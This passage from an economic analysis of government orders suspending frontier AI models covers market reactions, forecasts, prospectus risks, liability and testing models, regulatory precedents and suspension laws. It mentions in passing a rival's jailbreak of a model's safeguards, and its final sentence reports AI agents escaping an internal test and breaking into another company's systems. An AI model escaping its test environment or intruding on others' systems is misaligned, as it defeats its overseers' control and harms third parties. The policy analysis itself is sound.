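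Another reason Amazon is a poor indicator is that it sells rival models through its Bedrock platform and develops its own. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models and would not suffer much if the leader stumbled. The order's expected effect on Amazon's shares could therefore be negative or close to zero.

#### Rivals

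The sharpest move was in Hong Kong, where shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu rose by as much as 48% on 15 June and closed up 32.8%. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026), Wall Street banks were betting that cheap, open Chinese models would win the customers America had just turned away. JPMorgan and Bank of America had both raised their bets on the company.

Zhipu had also just released GLM-5.2, its most powerful model, to all subscribers to its coding plan. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) attributes the stock's rise to the model and treats the American order as a coincidence. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a good new model is worth more when foreign customers are looking for a replacement. Zhipu unveiled the model within hours of Anthropic's withdrawal, so it may have chosen the date to take advantage of the order.

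The French cloud company OVH reached its highest share price since 2023 in the same period. But Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* notes that investors had already been buying European companies that might benefit from a move away from American technology. It concludes that, in general, investors talked about the risk without changing what they would pay. Bobby Molavi of Goldman Sachs said that frontier AI was becoming "state-supervised strategic infrastructure", and Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt Securities saw an "obvious disruptive risk to the entire AI growth story". Technology shares nonetheless stayed close to their highs.

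### How FutureSearch changed its forecasts

FutureSearch also forecast Anthropic's value and listing date before and after the order, and updated these forecasts when the government lifted it. A forecast, unlike a market price, comes with a range of outcomes and stated reasons, so readers can see which part of the range the order affected. FutureSearch considered each range below 80% likely to contain the outcome.

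| | Before the order | 18 June | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median listing date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the range | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |
| Median value 90 days after listing | $1.05tn | $1.09tn | About $1.1tn |
| Low end of the range | $750bn | $627bn | About $720bn |

FutureSearch's median estimate of the company's value rose during the suspension, but FutureSearch does not attribute the rise to the order. SpaceX had just listed at $1.77 trillion, which raised FutureSearch's estimates for large AI companies generally. The order's effect appears at the low end of the estimated range, which fell by 16% and then regained about three-quarters of the loss.

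FutureSearch also considered three scenarios for relations between Anthropic and the government, lowering its estimated chance of a clean reconciliation from 42% to 30% and raising that of lasting conflict from 10% to 22%. In the conflict scenario, the government keeps the best models under permanent restrictions and Anthropic goes public in late 2027 or 2028. These changes fit the valuation formulas, because the order mattered mainly as a sign that longer restrictions might follow.

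The chance of a listing before 21 May 2027, which fell from about 88% to 78%, is a better measure than the shift in the late end of the listing dates. FutureSearch's original forecast ran only to May 2027, so its first late date was at the edge of the period it was considering. The forecasts are also one forecaster's judgements, made with no money at stake. Anthropic listed about four weeks before the December median, at a value almost 40% above the June median. That error is much larger than any effect FutureSearch found from the order.

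FutureSearch expected only a partial recovery even after the models returned, for two reasons. Investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's main product, and FutureSearch thought the restrictions would probably end in a deal that gave officials some continuing control. Anthropic's promises in June were a mild version of such a deal.

### What the prospectus warned

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

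The warnings about government action cover both risks in the formulas. Anthropic's warning about a repeat of the June restrictions concerns temporary suspensions. According to Business Standard, the company also fears harm to its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors. A developer that loses researchers because of a suspension may be weaker for years after the model returns.

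Other warnings concern lasting losses. Zhou reports that future laws or executive orders could require technical controls on access and limit where Anthropic may deploy its models, shrinking the market it can serve. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks. A government that nationalises a company may pay its shareholders, so their loss could be smaller than the complete loss that *h* represents.

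The prospectus also discusses the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that because of this dispute, customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers could react the same way to the threat of another suspension, even in years without one.

These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the government is to act. Shareholders can sue a company that omits an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every one they can think of. Anthropic gives no probability of another order and no estimate of the cost. The warnings do show that its lawyers considered the risk important enough to describe almost four months after the models came back.

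Investors also have to consider how Anthropic would respond to an order. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its public purpose. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to accept or fight a government request against its judgment.

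### What the listing price can and cannot show

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Strong demand let the company sell 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, 55% more than in May, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Miami Herald. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which put the company on course for a value of $2 trillion (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*).

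The order didn't stop Anthropic from raising a very large amount of money. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the listing price. They know the company well, but they also have commercial reasons to keep it in business.

Investors may have accounted for the risk even though the price has risen since May. If they applied a 9% discount, a price of $1.5 trillion means they would otherwise have paid $1.65 trillion, but nobody can observe that second price. The rise shows only that good news outweighed any discount they applied.

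Anthropic had plenty of good news, including revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Some of the increase in its value may also be cash from the sale. If the $1.5 trillion includes the roughly $105 billion the company raised from the public and its partners, the existing business gained about 45%.

Dividing the company's value by its revenue removes some of the effect of growth, but the result depends on which day's price is used. In May investors valued Anthropic at about 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. If annualised revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October, as Sacra estimates, the listing price valued the company at 18.8 times revenue, roughly 9% below the May multiple. That happens to match the discount for a 0.5% hazard, but the opening price the next morning was about 25 times revenue, over 20% above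 the May multiple. There was no news about suspensions between the two prices.

Sentiment towards AI companies had changed several times as well. Chip shares fell sharply in early June and recovered within weeks. By November, according to Oreskovic, investors were worried about a change of leadership at Nvidia and public opposition to data centres. Anthropic might have listed at a higher price in a calmer month, even if the risk of suspension had been the same.

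Anthropic's accounts do not show the risk separately either. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, mostly from its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required the company to record a larger debt to the noteholders. The loss therefore reflects investors' optimism more than any damage from the government.

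### What a sound event study would need

Economists measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market and subtract that from what happened when the news arrived:

abnormal return = *Rᵢ* − (*α* + *βRₘ*)

*Rᵢ* is the return on the company's shares and *Rₘ* is the return on the market. The researcher estimates *α* (the shares' usual drift) and *β* (their sensitivity to the market) from an earlier period without the news.

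Amazon's abnormal return on 15 June depends heavily on these choices. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1, the return is +0.06 percentage points against the Nasdaq. If *β* is 1.2, it is −0.56 points. Against the S&P 500, which rose 1.7%, it is about +1.5 points with a *β* of 1. A researcher could therefore report a gain, a loss or no effect because of the choice of *β* and index, which is unrelated to Anthropic.

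A better study would start with shares in the developer itself, which have existed only since 19 November. It would use prices from the minutes around an announcement, so that other news had less time to affect them. The June order was almost the worst case for this method, because it came after American markets had closed for the weekend, and traders learned of the Iran agreement before the markets reopened.

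Measuring an order's effect on share prices would also require several events. If unrelated news moves a partner's shares by 2% on a typical day and an order moves them by 0.185%, a researcher would need about 450 independent orders to have an even chance of distinguishing the effect from zero at the usual standard of evidence. If an order moves the developer's own shares by 3.7%, one or two might be enough.

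If an order lowers a developer's share price, lifting the order should raise it, and the share prices of rivals that the government leaves alone should move in the opposite direction each time. Seeing this pattern would help to rule out coincidence. The partial return of Mythos on 26 June and the end of the restrictions on 30 June could have provided such a test if Anthropic had been publicly listed.

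Even a perfect event study measures only a change in expectations. Linthicum thought that anyone investing in these companies should have expected government intervention. If most investors already did, the price included a discount for that risk before June, and the order would have moved it only slightly. Researchers could learn more about the level of the risk from options. A put option pays out when a share falls below a set price, so the cost of insuring against a very large fall in Anthropic's shares shows how much investors fear one. That cost would still reflect every possible cause of such a fall, including suspension, so researchers would have to look at how option prices changed when governments acted.

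### How the risk reaches listing dates, lenders and insurers

FutureSearch thought the order would delay Anthropic's listing mainly through disclosure. A company's prospectus has to describe any active order against its main product, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, reviews that description. One extra round of questions could have pushed the listing past the end-of-year holidays. Because the order ended in June, Anthropic could describe it as a past event.

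A delay in raising money is expensive for a company that needs it. Anthropic could have received as much as $118 billion from the listing and its partners' purchases. Borrowing that amount for three months at an assumed 8% a year would cost about $2.4 billion, or about 17 times the sales it lost in June, but Anthropic had enough cash to wait without borrowing. A smaller developer might have had to sell shares privately at a lower price or postpone its next model.

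Now that Anthropic is listed, it also has to decide how soon to tell shareholders about any new order. Is-informed letters are confidential, but an order against a leading model would affect the share price. Employees who know about such an order must not trade on it.

Lenders see the risk differently from shareholders. A lender receives fixed interest however well the company does, so it gains nothing from a better best case and loses from a worse worst case. FutureSearch's June forecast, with a steady median and a lower bottom end, is the kind of change that worries lenders most. The extra interest they should charge is roughly:

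extra interest = *h* × (1 − share of the loan recovered after a default)

If *h* is 0.5% and lenders recover 40% of their money, they should charge an extra 0.3 percentage points in interest, or $30 million a year on a $10 billion loan. They may instead ask the developer to keep a minimum amount of cash, or treat a long suspension as a breach of the loan agreement. The second condition is dangerous for the developer because lenders could demand repayment just as its revenue stopped.

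Insurance could in principle spread the cost of short outages. If an 18-day suspension costs $200 million and happens every two years on average, the average loss is $100 million a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. But ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage, so a developer would probably need a special one. The insurer would worry that an insured developer had less reason to fix its safeguards quickly or cooperate with officials. It might also face several claims at once, since a government alarmed by one model may restrict others with similar abilities.

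Large losses are even harder to insure. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such an incident would also be the most likely cause of a long or permanent suspension. The developer could then face damages claims beyond its insurance while losing the revenue to pay them. A calculation based on lost sales alone therefore understates the harm of a permanent suspension to lenders and shareholders.

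## Investment, safety effort and competition under government control

A developer that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns. Even Anthropic's $146.6 billion in available funds could not cover an accident that cost $1 trillion, so the victims would bear most of the loss. This is a large part of the economic case for letting governments stop a model before it does harm, instead of leaving victims to sue afterwards.

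### Why developers may take too much risk

When a sale harms people who took no part in it, economists call the harm an externality. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, neither the developer nor its customer pays for the cancelled operations unless a court makes them. A developer that ignores such harm will release some models that do society more harm than good.

Liability, the duty to pay damages, gives the developer a reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt. The choice depends on whether the company or the regulator knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims could successfully sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.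 Developers usually know their own models best, which favours liability. But they may be unable to pay, and victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used, both of which favour rules.

Suppose a million customers would each pay $100 for a model. There is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous flaw, in which case their use of it would cause $20 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $200 million, twice what the developer would earn, so an immediate release to everyone is a bad idea. Whether liability prevents it depends on how likely the developer thinks the flaw is and how much it could pay in damages.

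| The developer | Damages it expects to pay | Releases to everyone at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true risk and can pay in full | $200m | No |
| Knows the true risk but can pay only $5bn | $50m | Yes |
| Can pay in full but puts the risk at 0.2% | $40m | Yes |

### Testing a model before releasing it to everyone

A small test can be much better than either a ban or an immediate release. If 10,000 of the million customers try the model first, they get $1 million of benefit and cause $2 million of expected harm. Suppose this is enough to reveal the flaw if there is one. The 99% chance that the model is safe and everyone can use it is worth $99 million. Testing therefore gains $98 million overall, while a ban gains nothing and an immediate release loses $100 million.

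Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how a government could bring about such a test. They consider one developer that sells an algorithm over two periods. In slightly simplified form, the developer wants to release it to everyone if:

*u* ≥ *χe*

Here *u* is what a user would pay and *e* is the harm that the developer expects each user to cause each other person. *χ* is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm like any other household and 0 if it does not suffer at all. Society gains from a release only if:

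*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*E*

*N* is the number of people exposed to the harm, and *E* is the regulator's estimate of the harm per user. The developer does not count the harm to the other *N* people. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, so the developers' estimate, *e*, is no larger than *E*.

Having to pay damages makes a developer take harm to others into account, but an optimistic developer still underestimates how much it will pay. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism. But it cannot observe what developers believe, and they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

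A limit on the number of test users avoids this problem. Without one, every developer would test on more people than the regulator wants, so each tests on as many as the limit allows, whatever it believes. The regulator then studies the results and either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders it withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best possible outcome under their assumptions, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm.

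The right size for the test depends on how quickly information increases with the number of testers. If the chance of discovering the truth rises with the square root of that number, reaching certainty only at a million testers, the formula gives a test of about 245,000 people in the example above.

Guerreiro and colleagues make several assumptions that are doubtful for frontier models. They assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. But a single spy among 10,000 testers of a model that is good at hacking could do far more than a ten-thousandth of the total harm. They also assume that the government can reverse a release, which is impossible with an open-weight model. When a release can't be reversed, the best policy is either to allow it or to forbid it. Finally, they judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that wrongly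 banned useful models would count as having done well.

Three years earlier, the same economists reached a different conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023). They found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that combining cheap tests with liability came close to the best outcome. The ranking of policies evidently depends on how one sets up the problem. Testing is useful in both analyses, so the case for it is firmer than the claim that approval makes liability unnecessary.

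Companies sometimes run such tests without being asked. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that many people found this implausible when they first presented their work. They now cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as an example.

### Hold-up and the value of waiting

Guerreiro and colleagues begin with a developer that has already designed its algorithm, but government control can also affect whether a developer invests in designing one.

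Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and would earn $12.5 billion after the cost of serving customers. The developer expects a profit of $2.5 billion, so it trains the model. The government then demands conditions that cost $3 billion. The developer accepts because it cannot recover the training cost and $9.5 billion is better than nothing, but it loses $0.5 billion on the project. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it can hurt the government too. A developer that foresaw the demand would not train the model, and the government would get neither the model nor the safeguards it wanted. Both sides would be better off if the government could credibly promise beforehand that the conditions would cost at most $2 billion.

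A complete refusal does more damage. In this example, a 20% chance that the government will never allow the model to be sold eliminates the expected profit.

Even a project with a positive expected profit may be worth postponing. If the chance of refusal is 15%, investing now yields an expected profit of 0.85 × $12.5 billion − $10 billion, or about $0.6 billion. If the government will announce its decision in a year, before the developer has to spend anything, the developer can wait and avoid training a model it cannot sell. Waiting gives it an 85% chance of earning $2.5 billion, and that chance is worth about $1.9 billion today at an interest rate of 10%.

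Waiting can also reduce the model's earnings, however, because rivals keep working. If the delay reduces them to $10.5 billion, waiting is worth only $0.4 billion and the developer should invest at once. Waiting and investing at once break even when the delay cuts earnings by about 14%. Frontier developers can easily lose that much in a year, so they have less reason to wait than a company building a power station.

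Waiting also helps a developer only if it resolves the uncertainty. Waiting for a promised rule can do this, but a developer learns little by waiting when officials decide case by case and have never seen the model it plans to build. Their discretion still lowers expected profit, and a year's delay does not remove the risk.

Research on other industries broadly supports this reasoning. Goel's *Research spending under regulatory uncertainty* (2007) finds that when firms compete to invent a product that regulators will examine afterwards, a higher chance of regulation reduces research spending. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* says that the discouraging effect of uncertainty, especially on smaller firms, is one of the clearest findings about regulation. Anthropic's spending commitments nevertheless kept growing after the June order, which suggests that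 the company thought falling behind was a greater danger than another suspension.

### When control makes developers more careful

A developer has a financial reason to improve its safeguards if:

cost of the safeguards < reduction in the probability of suspension × loss from a suspension

Suppose a long suspension would cost a developer $4 billion, and the government suspends only models that fail a published test. Safeguards costing $300 million cut the chance of failure from 20% to 5%. This saves the developer $600 million on average in suspension costs, so it buys the safeguards.

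If officials also act on considerations unrelated to safety, the same safeguards might lower the chance of suspension only from 20% to 15%. That would reduce the developer's expected loss by $200 million, which is less than the safeguards cost. If the developer could instead lower the chance to 10% by spending $50 million on lobbyists and advisers with friends in the government, its expected loss would fall by $400 million. It would therefore hire them and skip the safeguards.

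A short suspension provides little incentive for safety effort under either system. Anthropic lost an estimated $137 million in sales in June, so cutting the risk of such a loss by 15 percentage points is worth only about $21 million. Any stronger incentive has to come from the possibility of a longer order or of losing customers' trust.

A predictable rule can also help developers that want to be careful but fear falling behind their rivals. A developer loses far less from a delay when its rivals have to wait too, so developers may welcome a month of compulsory testing that none of them would choose alone.

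A fixed test may lead developers to train their models to pass it and neglect dangers it does not cover. Some discretion is therefore useful for dealing with new dangers. A government can limit the damage this discretion does to incentives by stating in advance what kinds of evidence justify an order, and by explaining afterwards how each case met that standard.

The events of June fit both accounts. Anthropic built a better classifier and the government lifted the order, so safety work was rewarded. But Anthropic also sent a co-founder to the talks in place of its chief executive to reduce friction. Some contact with officials is useful because they need technical information to judge a model, but it becomes wasteful when access matters more than the information.

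Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned a month before the order that review before release would let an administration extract concessions from developers. Officials might start by demanding safeguards against cyberattacks and later demand that a model agree with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where officials introduced a light registration system for algorithms and later began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. American courts and elections are stronger checks than China's, so the comparison shows what could happen more than what is likely to happen. Loesel proposes voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's CAISI instead, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 showed that the government keeps some leverage under that approach too.

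### Which competitors gain

Fixed compliance costs favour large developers. A licence that costs $100 million a year in tests, lawyers and security would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales, but 25% of the revenue of a developer with sales of $400 million a year.

A government can exempt smaller developers, but companies may then avoid growing past the threshold. French firms face extra obligations once they have 50 employees. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, describes a study of more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007. When a firm's market grew by 10%, which would normally encourage innovation, firms just below the threshold, with 45 to 49 staff, were 11 percentage points less likely to innovate than smaller or larger ones. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, add that only minor innovations declined.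 A firm that expects to cross the threshold anyway has reason to pursue an innovation big enough to justify the cost of the extra obligations.

If an AI rule sets its threshold by the amount of computing used in training, developers just below it might hold back small improvements or look for improvements that the measure misses. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to make sure the measure can be changed as well as the cutoff.

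Delays aimed at the most capable model help followers, which is the opposite of what fixed costs do. The best evidence comes from medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared how long companies waited for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The study covers 30 years of data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The first companies to enter a market for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that followed. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to enter first, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

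The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and approval became faster when the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation* describes Stern's distinction between not knowing how a device works and not knowing what an application should contain. Officials can resolve the second kind of uncertainty before a product exists. For example, a government that published its requirements for AI models with dangerous hacking abilities could shorten the wait for the first developer to build one.

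The length of the delay is harder to apply to AI models. A rival had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, so a 7.2-month wait could use up the whole period in which a model can command a premium. A device maker might also regain some of the lost time through longer patent-like protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three extra years of such protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. A longer patent would do little for an AI developer because it would not stop a rival from building an equally good model in a different way.

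#### When a rival reports a flaw

A competitor can gain from telling the government about a real flaw. Suppose the suspended model earns $21 million a day, about what Fable's 11.4% share would bring in at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. If customers take 30% of that spending elsewhere and one rival captures half of it, the rival gains $3.2 million a day, or $57 million over 18 days. Finding a way past a model's safeguards might cost far less.

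A competitor's report of a flaw can be accurate and valuable whatever the competitor stands to gain, and competitors have the skill to find flaws that officials would miss. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable jailbreak, had interests on both sides because it was a rival of Anthropic and one of its shareholders. A company that reports a flaw also risks the government discovering the same flaw in that company's own models.

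Officials can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by testing rival models for the same flaw before they restrict one of them. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because customers who depend on a model may keep quiet about its flaws if every report might lead to a shutdown.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked and removed the time limit. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the average annual number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

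Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

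In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object that Peltzman's equation leaves out other possible causes. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, and scientific progress had made safety tests more demanding. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious. These changes also affected Britain, but its rules tightened less during the 1960s, so Grabowski and colleagues used it as a comparison.

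Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. If the British decline reflects everything except regulation, the law roughly halved American research productivity. In a fuller analysis, Grabowski and colleagues similarly estimated that regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. They deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the effect of regulation, so the truth probably lies between their estimate and Peltzman's.

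Peltzman's overall judgement of the law applies poorly to AI because he compared lost innovation with money wasted on ineffective drugs and left the law's effects on safety to a separate study. The American interventions of June 2026 were about whether Fable was dangerous, not whether it worked. His finding about costs and the growth in waiting times are more relevant. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the FDA took seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. If AI review times grew at the same rate, reviews would soon outlast the models being reviewed, so a deadline matters more for AI than it did for drugs.

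Lighter approval requirements do not necessarily make products less safe. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers presents evidence that easing the rules for some medical devices encouraged innovation, helped small firms and could improve safety. Safety could improve if companies worry more about lawsuits when they can no longer point to official approval. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because their worst accidents would cost more than any developer could pay.

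### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people more control over their personal data. This raised app developers' costs and made it harder to earn money from advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

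The apps that left after the law were mostly ones that few people wanted, because their developers already knew how many users they had. But developers cannot easily predict which new apps will succeed, and the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly the same proportion as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%, before counting any gain in privacy.

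GDPR applies to any app with European users, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers could not easily find an unaffected comparison group. Other changes in the app market around 2018 may therefore explain part of the fall. A survey of 650 German developers suggests that GDPR did have an effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

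Frontier developers are few and rich, so a similar rule would not drive out a third of them. The thousands of small companies that build products on their models are a closer match. If a licensing rule also applied to these companies, many might leave the market, including some whose products would have become popular. Limiting the rule to the underlying model would avoid much of this loss.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

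Aviation offers a precedent for suspending a product already in use. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept it on the ground for 20 months. Boeing's commercial aircraft deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and in January 2020 the company put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion.

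The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, relying on Boeing's own employees for much of the work, but later grounded it. The power to suspend was therefore still needed after approval before release. Sales did not recover everywhere when the American grounding ended, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. Foreign regulators could similarly keep a restriction on an AI developer after its home government has dropped one.

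Boeing had some advantages that an AI developer lacks. It could store finished aircraft and deliver them later, and airlines that wanted to switch had only one large alternative, Airbus, whose order book was full for years. An AI company's customers can often move to a rival within days. However, Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguards in weeks and could send the new version to every customer at once, while Boeing had to modify hundreds of aircraft and airlines had to retrain their pilots. A suspension of an AI model can therefore be much shorter, but the developer may lose more customers each week.

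### How approval can raise demand

Approval by a trusted regulator also makes a model worth more to buyers, which could offset some of these costs. Suppose a hospital would gain $1 million from a sound model and lose $3 million from one with a serious flaw. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of a flaw, the model is worth $200,000 to it. If the regulator's approval lowers that chance to 5%, the model is worth $800,000.

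Without a trusted judge, careful developers may be unable to charge for their care. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that in an unregulated market cheap, poor-quality drug trials would drive out expensive, good ones. Private testers could in principle solve this problem, but Peltzman pointed out that they would struggle to stop people from using their findings without paying, and that buyers might distrust a tester paid by the manufacturer. He therefore accepted that the 1962 law could have increased demand for new drugs by more than it added to their cost, although his results suggested that it had not. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) formally models how approval changes what consumers believe about the products on sale.

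Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compare medical device regulation in the United States, where makers of the riskiest devices must show that a product is safe and effective, with that in the EU, where private bodies certified only its safety. They find signs that buyers learned valuable information from the stricter American tests. An early summary of the paper estimates that more testing before sale in Europe could bring a gain equal to 20% of the market's total benefit. It also estimates that American policy was already close to the best balance between information and delay, so more testing there would have done more harm than good.

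An AI developer could benefit in the same way if its customers, like many hospitals and banks, are cautious and cannot test a model thoroughly themselves. Programmers who can judge a model's work within minutes would gain less from approval. Approval also goes out of date if the developer changes the model or someone finds a new way past its safeguards, so buyers would need to know which version the regulator tested and when.

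How much approval increases demand for a model depends on why buyers think it was approved. Buyers can infer something about the model if they believe that officials apply the same tests to every developer, but if they believe that approval follows political bargaining, they learn mainly that the developer has good relations with the government.

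## Designs for suspending models already in use

The cost of a suspension power to a developer depends on the details of the law behind it. The developer's expected yearly loss is roughly:

expected loss = *λ* × (*R* × *s* × (1 − *σ*) × *D* + *F* + *C*)

Here *λ* is the average number of orders a year, and the brackets contain the earlier formula for the loss from one suspension. Rules about who may order a stop, and on what evidence, change *λ*. The scope of the order and the notice it gives change the suspended model's share of revenue (*s*), the substitution rate (*σ*) and the spending lost from customers who leave (*C*). Time limits, appeals and restart conditions change the number of days (*D*). Any compensation is subtracted from the total.

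In the earlier example of a model that brings in 20% of Anthropic's revenue and has a 70% substitution rate, an 18-day suspension costs $200 million. One such order every ten years would cost an average of $20 million a year.

### Powers that already exist

Few laws set binding rules for stopping an AI system. Perez found seven that do among forty AI governance instruments, and they differ widely in what justifies a stop and what must be stopped.

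| Law | What justifies a stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The European Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Sale of the model in the EU |
| Vietnam, AI law | A serious incident | The system |
| South Korea, informatisation law | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| South Korea, AI law | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The violation |
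| China, generative AI rules | Refusal to correct illegal content, or serious circumstances | The service |
| China, rules on human-like AI | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a fault | The service |
| California, AI transparency law | A business customer disables the labelling of AI-made content | That customer's licence |

Only the EU's law has a binding provision aimed at general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, rather than the products and services built on them. The current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Perez points out that the request is binding in practice, because a provider that refuses faces a fine.

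The Commission intends to begin with much milder steps. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it would start with technical discussions and move on to demands for documents, tests of the model and corrective measures, with withdrawal as an option in serious cases. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases. This approach reduces a developer's expected loss, because the developer can often fix the problem while still selling the model. The Commission's AI Office also has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

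The evidence required for withdrawing a model, the most severe measure, is less clear than for demanding safeguards against a systemic risk. Before demanding safeguards, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

Amendments in 2026 left these powers in place but delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the requirement for a stop button. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

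California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative the developer controlled. Including training would have made a shutdown more expensive, because the developer could not have used its idle servers to work on the model's next version. But developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Customers could have used those statements to plan for a shutdown.

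### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

SB 1047 was mainly about developers' ability to stop their own models. H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is, according to Perez, the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into another company's systems.

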